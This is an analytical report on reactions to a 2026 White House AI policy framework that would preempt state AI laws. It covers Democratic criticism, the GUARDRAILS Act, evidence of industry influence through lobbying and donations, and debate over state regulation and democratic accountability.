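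Beyer's disagreement with the White House was partly about timing. The White House wanted Congress to set a national standard and override state laws in the same bill, while he wanted federal protections in place first. He did not name a law that would be enough. He probably meant "ensures" loosely, because on a strict reading no law could meet the test until it had been shown to work. He had written his own bill on transparency for AI models, so he presumably thought Congress could write an adequate law.

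Progressive groups criticized the framework more strongly. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it "a hollow document" and said preemption would effectively mean "no US regulation of AI at all", apart from the rules on nonconsensual intimate deepfakes that Congress passed in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. He also said the White House aimed to preempt "all state laws and rules dealing with AI", which is wrong because the framework has carve-outs. His claim about US regulation overlooks existing federal law that covers AI companies. Beyer's criticism is more accurate because he claimed only that the framework lacked clear federal safeguards, and it had hardly any outside child safety.

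Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that anyone content with today's social media guardrails would be "fine with the framework". Transformer compared the framework's protection for AI developers to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Technology companies have defended Section 230 for three decades in court and through lobbying, despite criticism from both parties. That history supports Beyer's argument about sequence, because companies have less reason to accept new duties in exchange for legal protection they already have.

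Beyer also complained that the framework "even seeks to limit congressional regulatory action". He did not say which part he meant, but he most likely meant the recommendation against a new federal rulemaking body. That recommendation was among the parts the technology industry praised, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Taken literally, the complaint is weak, because Congress can ignore the framework and presidents often tell Congress what they do not want in a bill.

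But a president can also veto bills, and Beyer had some reason to worry about barring states from regulating AI development without creating a new agency to do it. Updating the rules could then take another act of Congress each time, unless existing agencies got new powers.

Beyer's statement did not answer the Republican complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but some Democratic state legislators were working on an answer. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), nine of them from seven states, including New York, California and Colorado, were sharing bill language in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who founded it, said states should sometimes differ but that the differences "should be intentional". Such coordination could spare companies some accidental conflicts between state laws without federal preemption, though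 nine legislators could have only a limited effect when states were considering thousands of AI bills.

### Conditions for a deal

Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey was the clearest about what he wanted in exchange for preemption. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026), he called the framework "a half-measure" but credited it with "steps in the right direction" on child safety and energy costs. He thought preemption made sense only if federal law "effectively replaces what states have built" with a comprehensive standard that protects Americans.

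One could apply that test to an actual bill, at least roughly. A federal law without the safety frameworks and incident reports that California and New York require would presumably fail it. Gottheimer complained specifically about missing protections "around AI models and agent safety". He said voluntary standards "won't do the trick", apparently in response to the White House's preference for industry-led standards. He also asked for help for workers, better incentives for science and engineering education, and stronger protections against deepfakes, without saying which of these he would insist on.

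His aims were otherwise close to the administration's. He described a "Cold War-era-style race with China" that the country had to win, and he was working with colleagues on "clear and consistent rules of the road". The Foundation for American Innovation, which praised the framework, also wanted Congress to add transparency requirements for frontier companies. So it was at least conceivable in March that Democrats would accept preemption if Republicans accepted federal versions of the main California and New York requirements.

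In *Congresswoman Foushee Blasts White House AI Framework* (2026), Valerie Foushee of North Carolina said Congress must "put workers first" and safeguard civil rights and civil liberties. She wanted workers, civil society groups, academics and affected communities to have a say in how the country governs AI, and she cited two of her own bills to broaden participation, one of them on AI research at historically Black colleges and universities. She called preemption "the wrong approach" at a time when Congress had stalled, but did not say whether she would accept it in a law that included serious protections.

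Some of her criticism was too broad. She said the framework "ignores the real impacts" of AI on jobs, communities and local resources, including energy costs, but it had recommendations on job training and household electricity bills. Gottheimer gave it credit for those on electricity bills. Her complaint is more persuasive on jobs, because training is a modest response to the prospect of large job losses and, as Transformer noted, the framework doesn't mention widespread automation of work.

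Foushee also objected that preemption would restrict local leaders working on children's online safety and consumer protection. Her objection is strongest for AI-specific laws, such as California's chatbot law, because the framework would not preempt general laws on either subject.

Foushee blamed House Republican leaders for the lack of progress. Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had earlier convened a bipartisan AI task force that included Beyer and Clarke, and Foushee said Republicans had "walked away" from its work. By then she, Gottheimer and Ted Lieu of California were leading a House Democratic commission that was writing the party's own AI plan.

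Three days after the framework's release, Whitford (2026) reported in *Chilly reception from Democrats signals challenges for Trump's US AI framework* that several Democrats in leadership positions thought Trump had not proposed enough regulation to fill the gap that preemption could leave. Maria Cantwell was still open to a national law, while Lieu preferred to wait.

Before the framework existed, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the December order unlawful in *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025). But she added that if Trump wanted to deal with contradictory state laws, he could work with both parties to "debate and pass a federal standard". Trump arguably took a first step in that direction when he sent Congress his recommendations in March. In January, Lofgren had objected to Congress overriding state laws while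 failing to legislate itself, and her objection would still apply to a federal law as thin as the one the White House had outlined.

### The GUARDRAILS Act

Beyer introduced the GUARDRAILS Act in the House on 20 March, the day the White House released the framework. The name stands for Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards. U.S. Congress' *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) provides that the December order "shall have no force or effect" and forbids the use of federal funds to "implement, administer, enforce, or carry out" the order. Beyer's bill goes slightly further than Markey's, which would only cut off the money.

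Both clauses respond to the December order, not to the March framework. The White House had already delivered the recommendations that the order called for, and canceling the order would not withdraw them or stop Congress from acting on them. Congress could hardly have forbidden the framework anyway, since the Constitution directs the president to recommend legislation. Beyer's office connected the bill to the framework in its release, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, arguing that the framework reinforced the administration's commitment to preemption.

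Like Markey's bill, it would halt the order's task force and its threat to broadband funding. The Justice Department might still be able to sue individual states under its ordinary powers, because the bill would cancel the order without ruling out the legal theories behind it.

The bill would not create any federal safeguards either. Legisletter's *H.R. 8031* notes that it contains no new standards, regulator or penalties. This left Democrats open to a criticism similar to the one they had made of Republicans. The cases differ because repealing the order would leave state laws in force, while preemption would remove some of them. But the bill gave Republicans who wanted a national standard no reason to vote for it.

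The order suspends no state AI laws, so the sponsors were inaccurate in calling it a "moratorium" on them. Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat on the House communications subcommittee, described it better when she said it threatened states with "costly lawsuits" and tried to "hold hostage" their broadband money. Brian Schatz, the bill's Senate sponsor, warned in Beyer's release against preventing states from regulating AI. His wording became more accurate in *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, where he warned against discouraging them from doing so.

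The sponsors had different reasons for supporting repeal. Lieu called Trump's attempt to make law by executive order "a sham" and said he would welcome any effort to work "with, and not around, Congress" on a federal framework. The March recommendations could count as such an effort, though Lieu was talking about the order. Sara Jacobs of California, like Markey, attacked Trump's "Big Tech donors", but she also wanted Congress to write national rules that encouraged innovation. April McClain Delaney of Maryland made a business case, arguing in a release from her office that companies do better "when commonsense laws are in place to guide their decisions". A company that has to follow many states' laws could accept that argument for having rules and still prefer one federal set.

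Beyer's bill began with 33 cosponsors. By 23 June LegiScan's *Legislative Research* listed 35, after John Larson of Connecticut and Nikema Williams of Georgia joined. All were Democrats, ranging from progressives such as Rashida Tlaib and Ro Khanna to more centrist members such as Angie Craig and Hillary Scholten. Schatz introduced the Senate version, U.S. Congress' *S. 4216* (2026), on 26 March. His five cosponsors, also all Democrats, were Chris Coons, Lisa Blunt Rochester, Chris Murphy, Andy Kim and Tammy Duckworth.

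Clarke was not among the original House cosponsors and had not joined by late June. Her name is missing from LegiScan's list, and the bill is missing from GovInfo's *CLARKE, YVETTE D. (a Representative from New York)*, an official index that records her cosponsorships up to 26 May. Her absence is weak evidence of her views on the bill, because she had led the December letter against preemption and most Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where she sits, had not signed on either. Legisletter lists six of the committee's 54 members as cosponsors. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, was also absent from the June list, as were Lofgren and Jeffries.

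Gottheimer's absence from the list is easier to connect with his position, because he wanted to give up state laws in return for a strong federal standard, and repealing the order would not bring that closer. Yet Lieu and Foushee, who led the Democratic commission with him, supported the bill, which showed that Democrats could oppose Trump's order and still want a national law.

The bill never had much chance in this Congress. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees. Their Republican chairs, Brett Guthrie and Jim Jordan, had joined Johnson and other Republican leaders that same day in promising to act on the White House's proposal (*House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). The Senate version went to Cruz's Commerce Committee.

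At the beginning of September, the House bill was still in committee with no vote scheduled, according to *GUARDRAILS Act*, a page on Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Even if both chambers pass it, Trump could veto the repeal of his own order, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

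## The charge that industry wrote the framework

Clarke's phrase "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech" can mean that companies drafted the framework or worked on it directly, that the White House wrote it alone but gave companies what they had asked for, or that companies bought it with donations and lobbying. There is good evidence that the framework matches what companies had requested, at least on state laws and liability. There seems to be no public evidence that a company drafted any of it, though White House drafts seldom become public. The evidence that money bought it is weak.

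Critics had used almost the same words about the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described it as "written by Big Tech interests". They had helped organize more than 90 unions, consumer groups and other organizations behind a rival plan. That coalition called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry" before the White House had published the Action Plan, so it was judging the administration's general direction.

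### Who drafted it

Trump's December order assigned the drafting to Sacks and Kratsios, so in the literal sense government advisers wrote the framework. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Sacks and at least two other White House aides pushed for preemption.

But Sacks remained a technology investor while he worked at the White House. Although he sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story published by Michigan Public. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver. Sacks got a waiver for his cryptocurrency investments in March 2025 and another for AI in June, according to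 *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" meant to let Sacks profit from the job. The New York Times concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit", according to Fortune (2025). Sacks denied it, saying on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments.

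Sacks's holdings gave him a motive, but they don't show that he wrote any clause on a company's behalf. Weaker state regulation would help most AI investors, and Sacks argued for it openly. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, lobbied against Sacks's policies but told NPR that the conflicts of interest were not his main complaint. Bannon thought Sacks had bad judgment and cared only about the industry's dominance.

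Companies had access. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, lobbied for months for the December order, according to Michigan Public, and that order led to the framework. Sacks kept speaking up for companies after he left the adviser's post in the spring. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that Trump abruptly postponed a separate executive order on AI in May after Sacks raised industry concerns about it. The postponement came two months after the framework, but it makes it easier to believe that companies' views also reached the March text through Sacks.

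### What companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios heads, invited public comments on the coming AI Action Plan. More than 400 Hollywood stars replied, asking Trump not to weaken copyright. The companies' replies are a good record of what they wanted a year before the framework.

The closest match in wording concerns the ban on states regulating AI development. *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) called the AI development market "inherently a national one", with effects on commerce, national security and foreign relations. It proposed that the federal government regulate that market and that states police harmful conduct within their borders. The White House called AI development "inherently interstate" and also cited foreign policy and national security. It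 could have borrowed the argument from a16z, but these are also the standard legal grounds for giving a subject to Congress, so White House lawyers could have reached them on their own.

Google asked for protection against liability, writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The White House proposed a narrower protection, which would restrain only the states and cover only a third party's unlawful conduct. It left out Google's suggestion that developers should give business customers documentation, for instance on how they trained a model, so that the customers could comply with regulations. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the liability clause a "MASSIVE red flag" in *Quick React* (2026), because suing developers is one of the few ways to act against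 AI-driven scams and deepfakes.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained of 781 state AI bills and proposed that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government. The government would learn about the newest models and their risks, and in return participating companies would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. The March framework includes preemption but doesn't require companies to cooperate with anyone to benefit from it. OpenAI had also asked for sandboxes, which the White House recommended.

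Companies and the White House agreed that enforcement should rely mainly on existing law. Hedger (2025), writing for the trade association NetChoice, called the idea of AI as an unregulated "wild west" fictional, pointing to health privacy law, credit law, civil rights law and the FTC's powers over deceptive practices. His argument fits the White House's clause against a new rulemaking body. Google also wanted an approach "based on existing regulations" and the preemption of "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI.

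The industry did not get everything it asked for. OpenAI and Meta wanted the government to declare that training AI on copyrighted material is fair use, and Meta wanted Trump to do it by executive order, according to Platformer. The White House agreed with them about the law but asked Congress to leave the matter to the courts. NetChoice had asked for a national privacy law that would override state ones, but the framework contains no general privacy law.

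In some respects, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in late 2025, asked for more regulation than the White House did. It wanted Congress to require "AI model facts", a short disclosure of who built a model, when it was released, what period its training data covers and what it is for. California requires much more, including risk assessments and incident reports, but the White House did not recommend even the short disclosure. The firm also wanted a federal office to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological attacks. It said states should keep the ability to regulate AI use and to hear injury lawsuits, both of which the White House wanted to limit.

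On several points, the White House was more protective of AI developers than a16z, one of the strongest supporters of preemption, had publicly asked it to be. That makes it hard to believe that a16z dictated the text, but it doesn't help the administration much against the charge that the framework favors the industry.

### Pressure on Republican states

The White House had already opposed disclosure rules in its dealings with Republican state lawmakers. Its targets included Utah's HB 286, the bill on public safety and child protection plans, which would also have protected whistleblowers. In a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration’s AI Agenda".

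Officials also talked several times with the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, and urged him to drop it. A source said in Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) that the officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. The bill was dead by early March. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay, policy director of a Utah child safety group, blamed the memo.

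The White House contacted Daniel Perez, the speaker of the Florida House, about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights", which included parental controls on children's use of AI. Perez did not bring the bill to a vote. A source close to the House leadership told The Daily Signal that Perez had opposed it before the White House called, so the pressure may not have affected the outcome.

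Winters wrote that Sacks had personally called lawmakers in Utah and Florida, which would tie the pressure directly to an AI investor. But Axios and The Daily Signal, which broke the two stories, attributed the contacts to White House officials and did not identify Sacks as the caller. He may well have been behind the contacts, since he led the administration's campaign against state AI laws.

The intervention worked more visibly in Tennessee and Nebraska, where Republicans had introduced transparency bills similar to California's. Senator Ken Yager of Tennessee told a committee on 7 April that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment "at the suggestion of the White House". The amendment limited his bill to chatbots. The Nebraska bill shrank in the same way, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). Yager spoke less than three weeks after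 the White House told Congress that states should keep general laws protecting children.

An administration official told The Daily Signal that the Office of Science and Technology Policy opposed state AI laws because it believed they harmed technology companies. This is the most direct evidence of motive, but the official was anonymous, and someone can sincerely believe that what harms these companies also harms the country. Another White House official said that the administration supported AI regulation that protects minors and that any reporting to the contrary was "fatally flawed".

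Yet some of the companies could accept laws of this kind. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* points out that the Utah bill largely copied California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and Meta had called a "positive step". Axios reported when the framework came out that AI companies were "increasingly comfortable living with" state laws. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, suspected that the White House wanted to keep red states from passing serious protections because these would raise the standard expected of the national law. Keeping those protections from passing would benefit the industry whether or not any company had asked for it.

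In a countercharge, the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that two groups with progressive links were "quietly stoking the flames" in Utah. Outside groups were evidently working on both sides, which is normal for a contested bill.

### Gifts, lobbying and "payback"

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made the fullest case that companies had bought the framework. In the group's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*, he called it "an extraordinary payback" to companies that had given "pocket change" to Trump's inauguration, his White House ballroom and a film about Melania Trump, and had settled "bad faith lawsuits". Markey also spoke of Trump repaying donations.

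The payments to the inauguration and the ballroom are well documented. Trump's 2025 inauguration raised a record $239 million, and Microsoft was among the donors, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). Entrepreneur's *President Donald Trump Raised a Record $239 Million for His Inauguration* reports that Meta, Amazon and Google each gave $1 million, and that Apple's Tim Cook and OpenAI's Sam Altman each gave the same amount personally. Nvidia also gave $1 million, according to KVIA.

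The White House released a list of ballroom donors without the amounts they gave, and *Who's paying for Trump's $300 million ballroom?* (Landers and Barajas, 2025) published it in full. Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed $22 million as part of a settlement of Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from YouTube, according to Briefly's *See the list of donors funding Trump's new White House ballroom*.

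Companies also reported spending heavily on lobbying in the quarter when the White House released the framework. Except for Amazon's, the amounts come from *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Amazon's comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

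| Company | Federal lobbying, January to March 2026 | Trump's 2025 inauguration | White House ballroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $1 million | Donor |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $1 million | Donor |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $1 million | $22 million, through the settlement |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | Donor | Donor |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1 million | Donor, though not on the October 2025 list |
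| OpenAI | $1 million | $1 million from Altman | Not on the October 2025 list |

Axios puts Google's lobbying at $2.9 million, probably because it counted only Google's own filing and not all of Alphabet's.

The inauguration gifts can fairly be called "pocket change". Meta spent $1 million on lobbying about every 13 days in early 2026, and its gift was less than half a percent of what the inauguration raised. A small gift may still earn goodwill, but it is a poor explanation for a policy the administration had many other reasons to favor. Weeks after the inauguration, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

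The ballroom donations came too late to have put preemption on the agenda. *Warren, Min Release New Details on Trump Ballroom Donations* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, reports that Amazon first discussed a donation with the fundraisers in August 2025. By then Kratsios and Sacks had backed the ten-year moratorium, and the Action Plan had revived the idea of penalizing states for their AI laws. The donations could have helped keep preemption on the agenda after its defeat in the Senate.

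The donors also wanted other things from the administration. Sixteen of the 27 known ballroom donors faced federal enforcement cases or had seen the administration suspend them, according to Fortune (2026). These included major antitrust cases or merger reviews involving Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Warren and her colleagues had asked seven corporate donors about possible deals over such matters. Microsoft replied that a fundraiser had contacted it, and Comcast said it had expected nothing in return. Meta and Nvidia did not answer the question about a deal, which looks bad but does not prove that they made one, least of all one about state AI laws.

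Lobbying is the more likely channel of influence, because lobbyists can ask for specific clauses. Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported that they earned more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier. Six of the biggest companies, including Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI, together had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Issue One.

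Lobbying disclosures, however, list the subjects a company lobbied on but do not show what it asked for or got. Meta's covered data privacy, encryption and children's online safety as well as AI, while Microsoft's ranged from education to tax and digital trade. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the money went toward preemption. Meta, the largest spender, spent slightly less than in the same quarter of 2025, and NetChoice's spending fell from $110,000 to $60,000.

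Anthropic is a reason to doubt that lobbying money measures support for the framework. It spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the quarter, more than OpenAI and over four times what it had spent a year earlier, but it was also funding some of the opposition to the framework. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and its lobbying filing lists defense procurement and supply chain risk among the topics.

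### Campaign money on both sides

Much of the political money in the spring of 2026 was meant to influence what Congress did next. The largest group favoring preemption was Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* calls it a16z's super PAC and reports that the group endorsed Florida Speaker Perez.

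Nathan Leamer runs its advocacy arm, Build American AI. In Mitchell (2026), *‘The Framework Is Everything’*, he came close to claiming credit for the framework, saying it had "the realism and pragmatic approach we've been pushing for". But he also said the White House had left the text open-ended to make room for changes that conservative activists wanted.

Within weeks of the framework's release, another group, Innovation Council Action, announced that it would spend $100 million opposing AI regulation. Its backers included Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and Sacks, one of the two people who wrote the framework. The money came too late to have influenced the framework, but the campaign aimed to limit the rules that Congress might add to it. Technology companies and their leaders had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterm elections by the spring,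 according to Issue One.

On the other side, Anthropic backed Public First Action. Its leader, Brad Carson, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation and was among the framework's most prominent critics. Gold's *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI* quotes a post in which Carson compared the framework to saccharine, "empty of nutrition, certain to leave a bitter aftertaste, and probably carcinogenic". A reader who discounts a16z's praise because of its investments has equal reason to be wary of Carson's criticism, since an AI company helps fund his group. These financial ties don't settle whether either side's arguments are right, but they do mean that "industry" is too broad a word for the framework's supporters.

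Child safety groups had less to spend. The Alliance for a Better Future started on 23 March with at least $10 million and held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill within about two weeks. Its chief executive, Janet Vestal Kelly, called the framework "an excellent start" and was pleased with its age checks, though she wanted Congress to add stronger protections.

### The replies

Sacks defended the framework on Fox News, saying it would help parents protect their children online, shield communities from higher electric bills and protect free speech. Some of its recommendations would bind companies, including those for age checks and safety features on services that minors are likely to use. Under the framework, Congress would also confirm that existing limits on collecting children's data apply to AI training and targeted advertising. Winters, who disliked most of the framework, called that last point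 positive.

The age checks are the best evidence against the claim that technology companies simply got what they wanted. The White House recommended them while NetChoice, a major trade association, was fighting such checks in court. NetChoice's statement, *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, called the framework "a positive step forward" but warned that age and identity checks could threaten free speech and privacy, and cited the group's own cases in Arkansas, California and Ohio.

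The other duties conflict less with what companies had said they would accept. In its roadmap, a16z had already supported parental controls, a ban on children under 13 using AI without a parent's consent, and protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. These proposals are more specific than the White House's "features that reduce the risks", which Winters called a "squishy standard" that would leave companies to decide how to protect people.

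The clause on household electricity bills builds on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House announced earlier in March. If Congress made it enforceable, it could cost the companies that build data centers a lot of money. a16z, which mostly invests in smaller firms, had asked for something similar, saying that neither consumers nor startups should pay for the energy needs of the largest cloud companies. Weissman accepted the aim but objected to the White House pairing it with faster permits, which he said would relax environmental safeguards.

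The industry's main reply was that a single national rule is good policy whoever asks for it. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice argued that light regulation, "not 50 different confusing and conflicting regulatory regimes", had made the internet's growth possible. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, called the framework "a big step" and said the country needed federal rules to protect users and give innovators clarity. Lehane had also argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so heavy state regulation would put American companies at a disadvantage.

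a16z argues that state laws hurt small companies most. Its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, called a 50-state patchwork "a startup killer". Ramaswamy and colleagues note that some startups have no lawyer. When a state passes a new law, a small company may have to take engineers off its product to comply. a16z concedes that a patchwork "may burden large tech platforms" but says it could "cripple" small ones.

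If this is right, Big Tech is the wrong target for the slogan, because the largest companies can afford to comply with many sets of rules and might even gain if smaller rivals struggle to. The argument is reasonably strong for laws such as Colorado's, which can apply to a small business that uses software in hiring. It is much weaker for the frontier safety laws of California and New York, because their revenue threshold spares startups the heaviest duties. The White House opposed the Utah bill even though it applied only to companies above the same threshold. Congress could protect startups by exempting small companies from state AI laws, but the White House recommended preemption for companies of every size.

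## The argument that preemption weakens democratic accountability

A more serious objection, regardless of who wrote the framework, is that preemption would weaken democratic accountability. States are the only American governments that have passed broad rules for AI. A law based on the framework would cancel many of those rules and put little in their place. People would lose some protection, as well as the officials they could blame and vote out when AI harmed them. Robert Weissman, Brad Carson and state legislators of both parties have each made parts of this argument. Supporters of preemption have an answer to every part, and some of the answers are good.

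### How much the states have regulated

Weissman began with the lack of national rules. In Public Citizen's statement, he listed problems that states were trying to address, including political deepfakes, AI companions for children, automated health care decisions and worker surveillance. He conceded that states "aren't keeping up" with the risks. He was mostly right that action had come from the states, since Congress had passed little on AI beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

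Supporters of preemption say the states have done far too much. In March, Sacks said there were 1,200 state AI bills that year and that fifty states were going in fifty directions. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that applauded the framework, cited more than 1,100 bills in 2025.

Few of those bills became law, and fewer still bind companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025 by 21 November, of which 136 were enacted. MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for clients, defines "AI-related" broadly enough to include self-driving cars and budget items. Of the 136 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, mostly by penalizing the people who make or share them. Another 19 applied only to government agencies, and 26, such as those setting up study groups, imposed no duties. The remaining 26, about 2 percent of the bills introduced,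 put duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

Most of those 26 are narrow. One requires food delivery apps in California to let customers reach a human. Another stops Nevada utilities from leaving the final decision on emergency shutoffs to AI. MultiState classed only five as broad, including California's SB 53. None of the year's bills on algorithmic discrimination became law, and Virginia's Republican governor vetoed the one that came closest.

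Other counts are similar. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted only bills that could affect private companies' AI and found 210. Governors had signed eleven of them by October and had yet to decide on nine more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, checked the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*. He judged that about 40 percent were not really about AI and that roughly 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. Even Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought only a few dozen were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

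*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, counts 276 state laws on AI from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in twelve states, regulated AI developers or companies using AI. Twelve is probably a little low, since the 26 laws on MultiState's list for 2025 alone come from 13 states, but the number of states is still far below fifty.

Sacks can't fairly present 1,200 bills as a burden when most will never bind a company. But Weissman's list partly described what states were attempting, and canceling a few dozen mostly narrow laws would remove less than he implied. Most Americans live in states with no broad AI law.

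Preemption would block a few important laws, such as the California and New York safety acts, Colorado's act on automated decisions and the chatbot laws, along with whatever states would have passed next. The loss of future laws could be larger. States were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to a tally cited in *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the number was still rising and that the bills had sponsors in both parties.

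### What people would lose

The White House mainly answers that its carve-outs keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. This addresses much of the objection. For example, a landlord who turns away tenants because of their race breaks the law whether or not software is used to screen them.

In *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed*, Saubestre (2026), an analyst at New America's Open Technology Institute, used the example of a landlord to criticize the framework's clause on activity that would be lawful without AI. Saubestre argued that the clause wrongly assumes AI only speeds up what people already do. Software that screens thousands of applicants using records shaped by decades of discrimination can produce a pattern that nobody would tolerate if it were visible, but each applicant sees only one refusal. People seeking work, credit or public assistance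 face the same problem, and the framework has no due process or nondiscrimination standards for them.

This argument is persuasive about detecting discrimination. To prove discrimination, a tenant usually needs to see a pattern in data that the landlord or software company holds. The notices that Colorado's new law requires help tenants begin to detect it. If Congress preempted them, discrimination would still be illegal, but fewer people would learn that they had a reason to invoke the ban. Saubestre goes too far in saying that states would have no authority over anything outside the carve-outs. The general rule covers only "undue" burdens, though nobody knows yet how much state authority that word would preserve.

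*White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the carve-outs for not mentioning the privacy and AI laws that states have passed in response to new risks. It adds that the strength of any bill would depend on details the White House left out.

*How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, an opinion article by Carson (2026), applied the same objection to child safety. Carson argued that a state could still punish someone for sharing child sexual abuse material but could not check a model's training data for it before the model is released. He compared this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while forbidding anyone to test the planes.

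The comparison is a stronger argument against the lack of federal rules than against preemption. The federal government certifies aircraft, and few people would want fifty states to do it separately. If Congress required similar testing for AI models, Carson's example would support a single national system. The framework neither forbids nor recommends such a requirement, so for now it could come only from the states.

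He also faulted the White House for what it left out on child safety. The Kids Online Safety Act would have created a "duty of care" requiring platforms to take reasonable measures against harms such as sexual exploitation and addictive design. Dozens of advocacy groups turned against the House version in 2026 after members removed that duty. The White House did not ask for the duty to be restored, and its warning against "open-ended liability" suggests that it would oppose restoring it.

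Laws that survive preemption still have to be enforced, and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America wanted more money for federal and state consumer protection agencies. He wrote that the administration had so far "done nothing but cut and hamstring them". Winters welcomed the White House's request that Congress strengthen law enforcement against AI scams, but the White House did not specify an agency or an amount of money. His complaint is fair, since underfunding limits what existing law can do, but short budgets would be a problem without preemption too.

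Winters also did not trust the carve-outs. The White House had said that under the December order it would not target state laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children, as Fortune (2026) reported, but it had already worked against Republican bills of that kind in several states. That record is a reason to want precise statutory wording, but it doesn't show that a carve-out would fail once enacted, because judges would apply the text whatever the White House wanted.

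The critics are therefore right that people would lose protections, mainly requirements that apply before anyone is hurt, such as publishing safety plans, giving notice of automated decisions or building safeguards into chatbots. Their argument is weaker for harms that are already illegal.

### Which officials voters could hold responsible

State legislators were concerned about losing their own right to act as well as the protections themselves. Several had objected to preemption before the framework was released. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, promised to go to court if the administration tried to enforce the December order. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said Trump was "throwing the door wide open" to out-of-control AI development, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). In early 2026, Wiener told a conference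 that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell states to do nothing either, Broadband Breakfast reported.

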